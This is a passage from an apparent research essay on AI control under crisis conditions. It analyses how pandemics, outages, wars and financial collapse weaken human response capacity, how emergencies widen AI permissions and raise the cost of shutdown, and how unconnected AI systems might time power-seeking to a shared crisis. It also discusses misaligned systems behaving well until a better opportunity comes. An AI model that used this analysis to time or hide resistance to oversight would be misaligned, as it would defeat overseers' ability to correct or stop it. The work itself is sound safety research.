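4. The internet, telephones, water and fuel production fail in turn, which also stops deliveries of parts for repairing the grid.

AI systems would keep their power through the first two stages and lose most of it after the third. The most dangerous pandemic for control of AI systems would therefore be severe enough to empty offices but not power stations. Governments have good reason to keep power stations staffed even when offices are empty. In 2020 New York's grid operator housed some control-room staff on site to keep them from catching the virus, and Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that military personnel could fill vacant posts. Such measures save lives, but they also raise the multiplier if governments do nothing comparable for the people who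 supervise AI agents.

### Cyber incidents and outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally distributed a faulty update to software that many large organisations use to detect intruders. Windows computers that received it crashed, and many crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines. Technicians had to start many of them in a restricted mode and delete a file by hand. Airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres lost service, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 percent of the machines were running again within a week.

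Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, so society as a whole lost very little of its capacity to respond, though some organisations lost nearly all of theirs for a day or more. The fault did not affect Linux, the operating system on most servers that run AI models. The same failure today would disable people's office computers but leave most AI systems working. A similar fault in widely used Linux software could instead disable AI systems while office computers kept working.

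A cluster of outages in November 2026 affected both sides at once. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, list the main ones:

- On 11 November a Microsoft failure interrupted email, the Teams messaging service and the company's AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft traced it partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer.
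- On 13 November a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide halt to US departures in 25 years. It lasted more than four hours.
- On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments.
- On 17 November Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures of their own. The NSA lost an internal network that it uses for classified information.

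The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Someone breached an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. The outages are therefore poor evidence of a common weakness, but they show that several important organisations can fail in the same week by coincidence, and that one fault can take away both people's means of coordinating and an AI system they use. Without figures for either loss, we cannot tell whether the multiplier for the Microsoft outage was above or below 1.

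AI contributed indirectly to at least one of these failures. AI tools had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations rushed to repair them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to the repairs, because some systems did not restart properly afterwards. The volume of repairs also strains response capacity. The project that maintains the core of Linux fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Administrators who are installing updates have less time to watch their AI agents.

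Attacks add to the load. In September 2026, attacks had not yet risen to match the record number of repairs, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. By 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It blamed hacking programs built for security testing, combined with either cheap AI models that anyone can download or illegally resold access to other models. One such program was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. These attacks count as exogenous because people chose the targets, even though AI agents did much of the work.

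The NCSC's account is less alarming than the phrase suggests. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The tools are also noisy enough to detect easily, though the agency warns that later versions may be stealthier. It did not publish a count that could be used to estimate lost response capacity. David Chismon, one of the agency's technical heads, judges that defensive AI systems are not yet mature enough for organisations to rely on. This matters more for the multiplier, because it means human defenders have to do most of the extra work in the short term.

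A large cyberattack could also reduce AI power. Defenders often respond to an intrusion by disconnecting networks and resetting passwords, which cuts off AI agents as well as the intruder. An attack on a cloud provider might stop thousands of agents at once. Technicians usually repair the damage within hours or weeks, but it can reach every user of the same software within minutes, far faster than any disease spreads.

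### Wars

In early March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck several Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. Six months later, the Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and AWS had given up on recovering data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

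The strikes are the clearest recent evidence that war can destroy the machines AI systems need, but they also show that the systems may be little affected. Most AWS customers resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. An AI agent can be restored elsewhere in the same way if its operator has a backup and another data centre has room, but a town's engineers cannot. More than six million people left Ukraine within months of Russia's 2022 invasion, while the government moved important databases to servers elsewhere in Europe and kept many of its digital services running.

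Governments may now make computing harder to destroy. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. These would protect hospitals and banks that depend on computing, but in a later war they would also reduce the AI side's losses and so raise the multiplier.

Undersea cables are the other obvious target. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) reports that they suffer 150 to 200 accidental faults a year and that about 22 ships in the world can repair them. Operators normally reroute traffic while they wait for a ship, but several cuts at once can exhaust the spare routes and create a backlog of repairs. Twenty cuts in one week would give the fleet about five to seven weeks' worth of ordinary faults, and in a war some ships might be uninsured or belong to the other side. After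 an eruption in 2022, Tonga was isolated for five weeks and waited almost 18 months for full repair. In Vietnam, repairs took nine months after five cables were damaged in 2023.

Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026), which relays a Reuters report from October, quotes Iranian officials who intend to stop ships from repairing any cables that Iran cuts if the war resumes. The direct effect would be regional, since less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Nobody had damaged a cable there by late May, according to Cochrane's *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet* (2026). Far more traffic is at risk in the Red Sea, since Cochrane estimates that about 30 percent of global traffic takes the route through Egypt and the Red Sea to the Gulf.

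Cutting a country's international cables can raise or lower the local multiplier. If the country uses AI services from abroad, it loses them, while its officials can still meet, phone each other over domestic lines and walk into a control room. The multiplier is then well below 1. If the country hosts its AI systems at home but depends on foreign specialists and security companies to manage them, it loses that help while the systems keep running, which can raise the multiplier.

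An attack on the electricity grid would probably stop AI systems before it stopped people. Denkenberger and colleagues note that gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation in 2013 and that repairs took about a month. Large custom-built transformers can take months or years to replace. They also describe how the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground could disable electricity over part of a continent, and they mention that people might shut down the grid on purpose to stop a rogue AI system. These outages would be terrible for people, who have only a few months of stored food, but they would not favour the AI side while they lasted.

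The recovery from a blackout may be more dangerous than the blackout itself. Suppose a blackout causes the same losses as the war in the earlier example, which had a multiplier of 0.2. Two months later, the data centres are back at full strength, but exhausted institutions have recovered only to 70 percent, and the multiplier is 1.4. Prolonged disruption could slow human recovery in ways that don't affect machines. Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Demand of Catastrophic Risk*, argue that scarcity, uncertainty, lost sleep and interrupted medical treatment wear down people's ability to cooperate and work. Their framework is conceptual and doesn't estimate how slow recovery would be.

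### Financial collapses

A financial collapse injures nobody directly, and every engineer who could switch off a server before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008 could still do so afterwards. Senior officials' attention ran short first. The US Congress took 18 days after the bankruptcy to pass a rescue law, and the House of Representatives rejected the first version. Budgets shrank more slowly. US state and local governments had cut more than half a million jobs by 2012, so they lost capacity to respond over several years, when the public had mostly stopped seeing an emergency.

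On the AI side, a financial collapse would first cut purchases of new computers. Google's capital spending, most of it on data centres and their equipment, fell from about 2.4 billion dollars in 2008 to 0.8 billion in 2009, even though its revenue grew. Amazon has committed 220 billion dollars to capital spending for 2026, Haranas reports, and the head of a company that works with AWS expects such investments to take two to four years to pay off. A firm that waits that long for returns needs its investors to stay patient.

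A cut in investment slows the growth of AI systems' power but doesn't remove the power they already have. Suppose the computing power available to them would double in a year without a collapse, and latent power grows at the same rate. If investment falls by two thirds, as Google's did, computing power grows by only a third. If budget cuts also remove a tenth of response capacity, R rises by a factor of about 1.5 over the year instead of doubling. People end the year with less control than they had at the start, but more than they would have had without the collapse.

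In a financial collapse, existing machines would mostly keep running, because their owners have already paid for them and gain from using them whenever revenue exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep. Even if an owner went bankrupt, its creditors would have reason to keep a profitable data centre open. Individual AI agents are more exposed, because an agent whose operator stops paying for computing soon loses it unless the agent has its own money. Bankruptcy could also leave agents running for a time under administrators who do not know what the agents have access to.

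No financial collapse has happened since AI agents came into wide use, so 2008 provides only indirect evidence about AI. How long a collapse lasts is easier to estimate, since the economic disasters Barro and Jin studied typically took years to reach their lowest point. A banking crisis can also spread to most of the world through loans and trade.

### Crises in combination

A severe crisis often brings others with it. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the term compound risk for disasters in which several hazards strike at once, and note that the combined damage can exceed the sum of what each would have done alone. They also describe work on "synchronous failure", which identifies three patterns behind modern global crises. Pressure may build for years before a sudden break, several stresses may coincide, or a failure in one system may spread to others. The severe pandemic that leaves power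 stations without enough staff is an example of the third pattern.

Combined losses depend heavily on whether the crises affect the same people. Suppose a pandemic and a war would each remove 40 percent of response capacity. If they remove the same 40 percent, 60 percent remains and the multiplier is about 1.7. If the losses are independent, 36 percent remains and the multiplier is about 2.8. If they remove entirely different people, only 20 percent remains and the multiplier is 5. All three figures assume that AI systems lose nothing, which becomes less likely with each additional crisis.

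One crisis can also prolong another. Repairs after the CrowdStrike failure required large numbers of technicians, many of them working in person at the affected machines. If a pandemic had kept half of them at home, the repairs would have taken about twice as long. A network failure would also do far more harm when staff are working from home, because many of them would lose contact with their colleagues and the systems they supervise. A pandemic combined with a cyber incident may therefore be a more plausible route to a high multiplier than either alone, since the pandemic would provide a long window and the cyber incident would cause a sudden loss of tools.

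Adding a crisis can also lower the multiplier. A war that cuts off electricity during a pandemic takes away the AI systems' advantage, but it does terrible harm to people who are already ill.

### How crises mobilise people

A crisis can also raise response capacity, because it gives people a common purpose and governments powers that they lack in ordinary times. If response capacity rose by 50 percent and AI power did not change, the multiplier would be about 0.67.

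The world wars are the strongest evidence that crises strengthen governments. US federal spending rose from about a tenth of national output in 1940 to more than 40 percent by 1944, and the government's civilian workforce more than tripled. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states developed much of their administration, including their tax systems, because they had to pay for wars. A government at war can requisition a data centre or order a company to stop operating an AI system. In peacetime, either would take months of litigation.

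COVID-19 also mobilised people within days. When the NHS asked for 250,000 volunteers in March 2020, about 750,000 people signed up in less than a week. Scientists and regulators had vaccines ready for use within a year of the virus's identification.

People also organise themselves without waiting for a government. Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s, and Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in Ohio in 1963, spent much of his career documenting that panic is rare. Survivors usually help one another, and neighbours carry out much of the early rescue work. On 11 September 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people away from lower Manhattan in about nine hours, with little planning. A large body of evidence therefore contradicts any assessment that assumes society falls apart as soon as its institutions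 falter.

This evidence is limited because most of the disasters in it were short and local, with an intact society nearby to send help. Stumpf-Biró and colleagues similarly object that existing models of how people respond to catastrophe assume that institutions will survive and normal conditions will return. People may also behave differently in a computer failure than after an earthquake, because they cannot see who needs help or what has gone wrong. According to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), the outages of November 2026 set off a spree of panic-buying. Stocking up is milder than the flight and looting of disaster films, and may even be sensible, but it does not repair anything.

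A lack of skills limits mobilisation more than a lack of goodwill. Volunteers can deliver medicine after an hour's instruction, but few of them can find a misbehaving agent in a bank's computers and withdraw its access without stopping the bank. That work requires moving trained people from other tasks, which helps only if those tasks can wait. Mobilisation may come too late, since the American war economy took years to build and a misaligned system might need only weeks to make its gain permanent. Governments may also strengthen the AI side by giving data centres priority for electricity and chips.

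Mobilisation therefore probably lowers the multiplier most in a long war that leaves a country's institutions intact, and least in a fast cyber incident that calls for rare skills. Its effect also depends on people recognising a problem with AI systems during the crisis. Wartime governments expanded to fight an enemy that everyone could identify. If AI systems quietly misbehave during a pandemic, people will direct their extra effort at the pandemic.

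### The likely direction of the multiplier

The estimates below compare conditions during each crisis with those just before it. They are judgments based on the cases above, none of which includes a direct measurement of the multiplier.

| Crisis | Response capacity | AI systems | Duration and spread | Likely multiplier | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Falls through absence and, more seriously, overload | Keep running unless power stations lose too many staff | Months to years; worldwide | Above 1; near or below 1 if the grid fails | Good data on absence, mostly from hospitals; none on AI oversight |
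| Cyber incident or large outage | Can fall to almost nothing in some organisations | Depends on which software fails and what defenders disconnect | Hours to weeks; to every user of the same software within minutes | Either way; well above 1 if only people's tools fail | Good accounts of single outages; no figures for both sides together |
| War | Falls where people flee, fight or die; can rise through mobilisation | Lose local data centres, power or cables, but operators can often move them | Months to years; usually regional | Either way; below 1 while power or connections are down, possibly above 1 afterwards | A few reports of damage to data centres; little on how institutions supervise AI in war |
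| Financial collapse | Falls slowly as budgets shrink; officials have little attention to spare at first | Keep running, but grow more slowly | Years; often worldwide | Slightly above 1, though R may stay below its earlier trend | Very thin: no collapse since AI agents came into wide use |

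## How emergencies give AI systems more authority and make them harder to switch off

People may give AI systems more power during a crisis, whereas the estimates so far assume that a crisis can only reduce it. A manager who has lost half the staff may let an AI agent approve purchases that a person used to check. The manager may also hesitate to stop an agent that is behaving oddly, because nobody is free to do its work. In the formula for the shock multiplier, a gain in AI power counts as a negative loss. If a crisis halves response capacity and emergency permissions double what the AI systems can do, R quadruples, and one of the two doublings comes from people's decision to grant those permissions.

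### How a war could loosen control

In an August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues propose three pathways for civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of great-power war, and these pathways largely involve decisions of this kind.

On the hasty deployment pathway, armed forces build AI systems into command, logistics or intelligence before they are safe enough. Delay is dangerous in a war. If making a system safer also makes it slower, less capable or less independent, a government that fears defeat has reason to accept the less safe version. The authors raise several objections to this. A failure in battle can be disastrous, so commanders might become more cautious about unpredictable systems. Developers might learn to align systems without significantly reducing their performance, which would remove the trade-off. Ordinary competition over AI might speed up deployment as much as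 a war would.

The objection about caution applies better to unreliable systems than to misaligned ones. A targeting system that often fails will probably fail in trials too, and commanders will reject it. A misaligned system that has reason to behave well would pass the same trials, and a hurried government is most likely to skip the slower tests that might expose it.

In the wider permissions pathway, a fragile state loses officials in a long conflict, and AI systems take over their work in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system could then use military data and internal messages to understand its situation more accurately, and use its authority to issue commands to pursue its aims. Because it could act without approval, early signs of misalignment could go unnoticed. Kempkey and colleagues point out that people can keep the power to override and audit a system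 whose permissions have grown. They add that AI could strengthen a weak state by improving its records or reducing corruption, though they find this possibility even more speculative.

In their view, much depends on whether AI assists human oversight or replaces it. Suppose a ministry has ten clerks. If an AI system drafts decisions and all ten check them, the ministry can go back to slower manual work when the system misbehaves. If the system replaces eight clerks, the remaining two cannot do the work without it, even if they have formal authority to overrule every decision.

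War can make problems with AI systems harder to detect and correct for two reasons. Leaders who expect early use of AI to decide the war may commit to systems that are difficult to remove later. Wars also bring together many AI systems and people with different interests, whose interactions can cause unintended escalation or collusion that no single operator can see. Monitors may lack reliable information from the conflict zone or be unable to trace a problem to a particular AI system. Even if they identify the system, there may be nobody with the jurisdiction and safe access to shut it down.

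The authors give reasons to doubt this too. Armed forces that adopt technology slowly may feel little pressure to deploy it, isolated systems do not interact, and satellite images and public data could make conflict zones easier to observe. They suggest that divided control may be the greater problem. For example, analysts abroad might identify the data centre from which a rogue agent operates but be unable to act because a militia holds the town.

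Because this is so speculative, Kempkey and colleagues treat it as a priority for further work "rather than a settled finding". They are unsure whether making systems safer really reduces their performance in the field, and whether wartime decision-makers prefer powerful systems to predictable ones. But time pressure and staff shortages also occur in pandemics and outages, so evidence on how organisations respond to these conditions doesn't have to come from a war.

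### What happened when moderators went home

The clearest natural experiment took place in March 2020, when YouTube and Facebook sent most of their human moderators home. YouTube's software normally flags a suspect video, and a person then decides whether it breaks the rules. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) explains that these reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. With few reviewers available, YouTube chose to let the software remove more videos without a check, rather than remove only what reviewers had time to check. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

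YouTube reported that total removals had more than doubled in a quarter. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the totals, and MyJoyOnline gives the number of appeals. The last three rows of the table are calculations from those figures and YouTube's reinstatement rates.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
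| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals that led to reinstatement | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |
| Reinstatements per 100 removals | 0.7 | 1.4 |

People appealed against about 3 percent of removals in both quarters, so appeals doubled only because removals did. However, appeals succeeded twice as often, so the number of videos reinstated roughly quadrupled. The number removed by mistake was probably higher than the number reinstated, because most people whose videos were removed never appealed. Compared with a year earlier, removals rose by only about 27 percent, since YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the same months of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020).

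YouTube limited the damage by assigning more staff to appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually close an account, for most videos that its software removed without human review.

By contrast, the change led Facebook to act against fewer posts about suicide and self-injury, according to its enforcement report for the same quarter, because that work depends heavily on human reviewers. Facebook also could not always offer appeals. When a company suspends appeals, it loses its best source of information about the software's mistakes, and a low number of appeals no longer means few people have complaints.

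In March 2020, the companies let their moderation software do more without human review, for reasons that most people would accept, and errors increased. The software had not become more capable, and it had no hidden aims. But the case is only weak evidence of a loss of control, because YouTube could restore any video the software had removed and could have reduced the software's role at any time.

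### The price of switching off

A crisis can also make people slower to stop a system they already distrust. Suppose a hospital network uses AI agents to assign beds, schedule staff and order drugs, and a supervisor suspects that one of them is misbehaving. Let q be the probability that the suspicion is right, L the harm from leaving a misbehaving agent running, and c the harm from switching the agent off. The expected harm from leaving it on is qL, so switching it off is better when q is greater than c/L.

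In ordinary times, staff can take over the agent's work with some delay. If leaving a misbehaving agent running does 100 units of harm (L) and switching the agent off does 2 (c), the supervisor should switch it off if the probability of misbehaviour is above 2 percent. In a pandemic, with the wards full and the schedulers ill, doing the work by hand could mean cancelled operations and missed doses. If c rises to 30, the threshold rises to 30 percent. A supervisor who thinks misbehaviour is 25 percent likely can then reasonably leave the agent running, because the expected harm is 25, compared with 30 from switching it off.

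The supervisor also needs more evidence to reach the higher threshold. Suppose one agent in a thousand misbehaves, and a misbehaving agent is ten times as likely as a well-behaved one to show each independent warning sign. One sign raises the probability of misbehaviour to about 1 percent, two signs to 9 percent and three to 50 percent. The supervisor would therefore switch the agent off after two signs in ordinary times and after three in the crisis.

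Warning signs may also be weaker evidence of misbehavior in a crisis, because sound agents behave oddly when they receive unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a misbehaving agent is only three times as likely as a sound one to show each sign. The supervisor then needs three signs, rather than two, to pass the ordinary shutdown threshold of a 2 percent chance of misbehavior. If shutdown is more harmful in a crisis and the threshold rises to 30 percent, that change alone also raises the requirement from two signs to three. Together, the two changes raise it to six. If a misbehaving agent shows one sign a week, it runs for about a month longer than in ordinary times.

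The threshold depends on the ratio of c, the harm from switching the agent off, to L, the harm from leaving a misbehaving agent running. A misbehaving agent may also do more harm in a pandemic, and if L rose fifteenfold along with c, the threshold would stay at 2 percent. But the hospital may count only the harm to its own patients. If the agent could also use the hospital's network to attack other organisations, and the total harm came to 1,000, the right threshold for society would be 3 percent, but the hospital would still wait until it was 30 percent sure that the agent was misbehaving.

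The supervisor might also be able to withdraw some of the agent's permissions without stopping it. Suppose that ending its authority to order drugs prevents 60 of the 100 units of harm but causes 6 units itself. This is worthwhile at any suspicion above 10 percent. Switching the agent off completely would then prevent the other 40 units but cause another 24, so it would be worthwhile only above 60 percent. A partial restriction lets the supervisor act much earlier, but it also gives the supervisor less reason to switch the agent off, which is dangerous if the remaining access is enough for the agent to do lasting harm.

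### Removing Claude from the Pentagon during a war

In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to remove Anthropic's AI model Claude while using it in military operations. In late 2024 Claude had become the first advanced AI model approved for classified networks, and the data company Palantir had built it into Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and helps choose targets.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Before talks broke down, an official acknowledged the Pentagon's dependence on the company, saying that if it dropped Anthropic, "there'll have to be an orderly replacement" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reports that Emil Michael, who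 led the negotiations for the Pentagon, later recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was. The Pentagon had apparently begun to rely on the model without first working out what would happen if it lost access.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Fortune (2026). When the United States struck Iran on 28 February, Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, was still using Anthropic's tools for targeting and intelligence, Quartz reports.

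Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude differed widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But technicians had to disconnect Claude from each tool separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving away from the tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Users inside the department expected a full replacement to take up to 18 months, Capacity (2026) reports.

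The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Anthropic's products. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the transition was about 90 percent complete and that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, the Pentagon confirmed to the BBC that it had stopped using the products (BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Several of the BBC's sources said that the military had used Claude until the start of that month, including in operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Michael's account and the sources' account can both be true if that work ran outside Maven.

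The department could probably have cut Claude off in a day, but replacing it that quickly would have disrupted operations. In the hospital example's terms, c was high because the model had become part of many people's work during a war. But the model had few permissions. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent and had not connected it to anything that could fire a weapon. An assessor who checked only the model's permissions would have missed how hard it was to remove.

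Claude was easy to remove in several respects. It did nothing to resist. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, so that forces would not lose tools during combat. Within hours of the break, OpenAI agreed to put its own models on classified networks. Officials would have had no such substitute if they had discovered a dangerous flaw common to several companies' models. But approvals on classified networks are unusually slow, so a hospital or a bank might replace a model sooner.

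We can't infer from the continued use of Claude in combat how much danger officials would tolerate, because they may not have believed the model was dangerous. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had gone beyond rejecting a supplier's terms and had punished Anthropic for refusing the government's terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in a separate case (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

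Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and the department now uses models from several companies. This should make it easier to drop any one of them but not all of them at once, which may become harder if staff start using AI for more of their work.

### Following advice under pressure

If people follow an AI system's advice without checking it, the advice has much the same effect as a command, even if the system has no permission to act. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In a 1999 laboratory study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated aircraft either alone or with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse on the monitoring task than those working alone. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and sometimes followed its recommendations even when reliable instruments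 contradicted them.

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide 26 people to a room, which it did badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 people followed the robot, though they could have left the way they had come in. However, the sample was small, and some participants may have assumed that a university experiment could not put them in danger.

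The evidence on time pressure itself is more mixed. In 2022 Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey published two experiments in which people searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an automated aid. When the advice came before the image, people did worse with less time, whether or not they had the aid. When people inspected the image before seeing the advice, less time hurt only those without the aid. In most cases, people with the aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rushed people therefore don't simply obey machines, and the effect of time pressure depends on whether they form a judgment before they see the advice.

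The aids in these laboratory tasks did not make mistakes deliberately. A misaligned adviser could give accurate advice for months and mislead people only on a crucial decision, when its record would give them little reason to check. The participants also had no say in whether to keep the aid, so their results are weak evidence of how willing an organisation would be to switch one off.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that commanders may trust military AI too much and follow faulty advice, and that people are less likely to notice failures in stressful or unfamiliar conditions. A model can also perform much worse in surroundings where nobody has tested it. A crisis may therefore make the advice worse just when people have least time to question it. They also note that some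 attack drones can switch between strikes that a person authorises and strikes that the AI carries out itself, depending on the mission. A commander can therefore give the AI more authority during a battle without deploying anything new.

An AI system's permissions can also widen in practice without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose a pharmacist approves 20 of an AI agent's drug orders an hour, or one every three minutes. If a pandemic raises the number to 60, the pharmacist has only one minute for each order and can no longer look up the patient's other medicines. The hospital's rules still require human approval for every order, but that approval provides much less protection.

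Replacing a distrusted system does not immediately remove this problem. Kahn told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the Pentagon's transition, because people who had learned Claude's typical mistakes would keep checking for those while the new model made different ones.

### Whether emergency authority is withdrawn

YouTube withdrew some of the software's extra authority within months. In September 2020 it planned to give human reviewers a larger role again, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), which cites the *Financial Times*. By the second quarter of 2022 removals had fallen to 4.4 million, well below the pre-pandemic level, though the fall may have had other causes.

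Governments have a mixed record of giving up emergency powers. The historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grew in each major crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but not to its earlier size. For more than two decades, presidents have annually renewed the national emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress repeatedly renewed some of the surveillance powers it granted in 2001 until 2020, when it let them lapse.

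YouTube had strong reasons to reverse course. The software made visible mistakes, the people affected complained, and the reviewers were still available. An AI system that performed well in a crisis would create no such pressure, so its operator might keep the arrangement and never refill the posts the system had replaced. Keeping useful permissions after an emergency is often the right decision. But a misaligned system waiting for a better opportunity would also perform well, so good performance during the crisis cannot show that the permissions are safe to keep.

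Emergency permissions that outlast a crisis weaken people's position in the next one. Suppose R was 1/8 before the crisis and the permissions doubled AI power. If response capacity recovers completely but the permissions remain, R settles at 1/4. In the earlier timing example, this would double the rate of crises severe enough to reach the threshold, from 2.5 to 5 percent a year, even if nobody deployed a more capable system.

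To notice that a crisis has given AI systems more authority, an assessor needs a record of what each system could do without approval beforehand, and measures that would reveal a change. At YouTube, the share of removals that no person had checked would have been far more informative than the share of removed videos that software detected first. The share detected first by software was 95 percent in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and 93 percent two years later, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*, but it doesn't show whether a person checked a video before removal.

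Several other signs would suggest that emergency authority is becoming permanent:

- The operator keeps renewing a permission, but now justifies it by lower costs instead of the emergency.
- Managers remove the posts of the people who used to do the work, or stop training anyone to do it by hand.
- Other departments build new services that depend on the permission, so that withdrawing it would now disrupt them too.
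- Human approvals take a few seconds each and almost never end in a refusal.

Expiry dates on emergency permissions would help, but an organisation can let every permission lapse and still depend on the systems as heavily as it did in the crisis. An assessor can test for this by measuring how much harm switching the systems off would do. If that harm measures 12 for the hospital network in a drill a year after the pandemic, compared with 2 before it, the supervisor's threshold is still 12 percent, six times as high as it used to be.

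## Whether many separate AI systems would act in the same crisis

A crisis can give AI systems more authority and make people slower to stop them, but this threatens human control only if enough of them stop cooperating at about the same time. People can usually isolate one misbehaving agent while the others keep working. Isolating hundreds within two weeks would be much harder, but it is not obvious why hundreds of systems with different owners and tasks would misbehave together.

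### Four kinds of decisive advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage and discusses when AI systems would have one. The term means roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

| Kind of advantage | What would have to be true | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
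| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from any other | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to any single agent |
| Coordinated | A set of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to arrange it | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and deny them ways to coordinate |
| Short-term correlated | A set of agents would disempower people if they all sought power within a fairly short period, even without coordinating | Hardest to avoid, because denying agents ways to coordinate is not enough |
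| Long-term correlated | The same, but over a fairly long period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one |

Carlsmith treats copies of a model as a single agent, whoever owns them, if they work towards the same outcome in the world. He includes later versions whose training preserved that aim. Copies that each care only about their own fate are separate agents. A thousand firms using the same model could therefore be running one agent or a thousand, depending on the copies' aims, which nobody can yet inspect directly.

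A crisis could contribute to any of the four, but it matters most for a short-term correlated advantage. An agent strong enough to take over alone can choose its own moment, and agents that communicate can agree on a date. Agents that never communicate are unlikely to seek power in the same few weeks unless something prompts them all. Carlsmith suggests that a war or a natural disaster could prompt them by making attempts more likely to succeed for many agents at once. Monitoring messages between agents would not prevent this, since each agent could learn of the crisis from the news or its own work.

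One reader of the essay commented that practically any external event might serve as the signal. A solar eclipse would fix a date as well as a war would, but a crisis, unlike an eclipse, also improves the agents' chances.

The more slowly people respond, the further apart the attempts can be and still overlap. Suppose that a system somewhere starts seeking power once every ten weeks on average, at random, and that people need two weeks to contain each one. Three or more systems are then uncontained at once about 0.1 percent of the time. If a crisis cuts response capacity to a quarter, so that containment takes eight weeks, the figure rises to about 5 percent, even though systems start seeking power no more often. If the crisis also prompts five systems to start in the same week, people face all five at once.

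### Acting now or waiting

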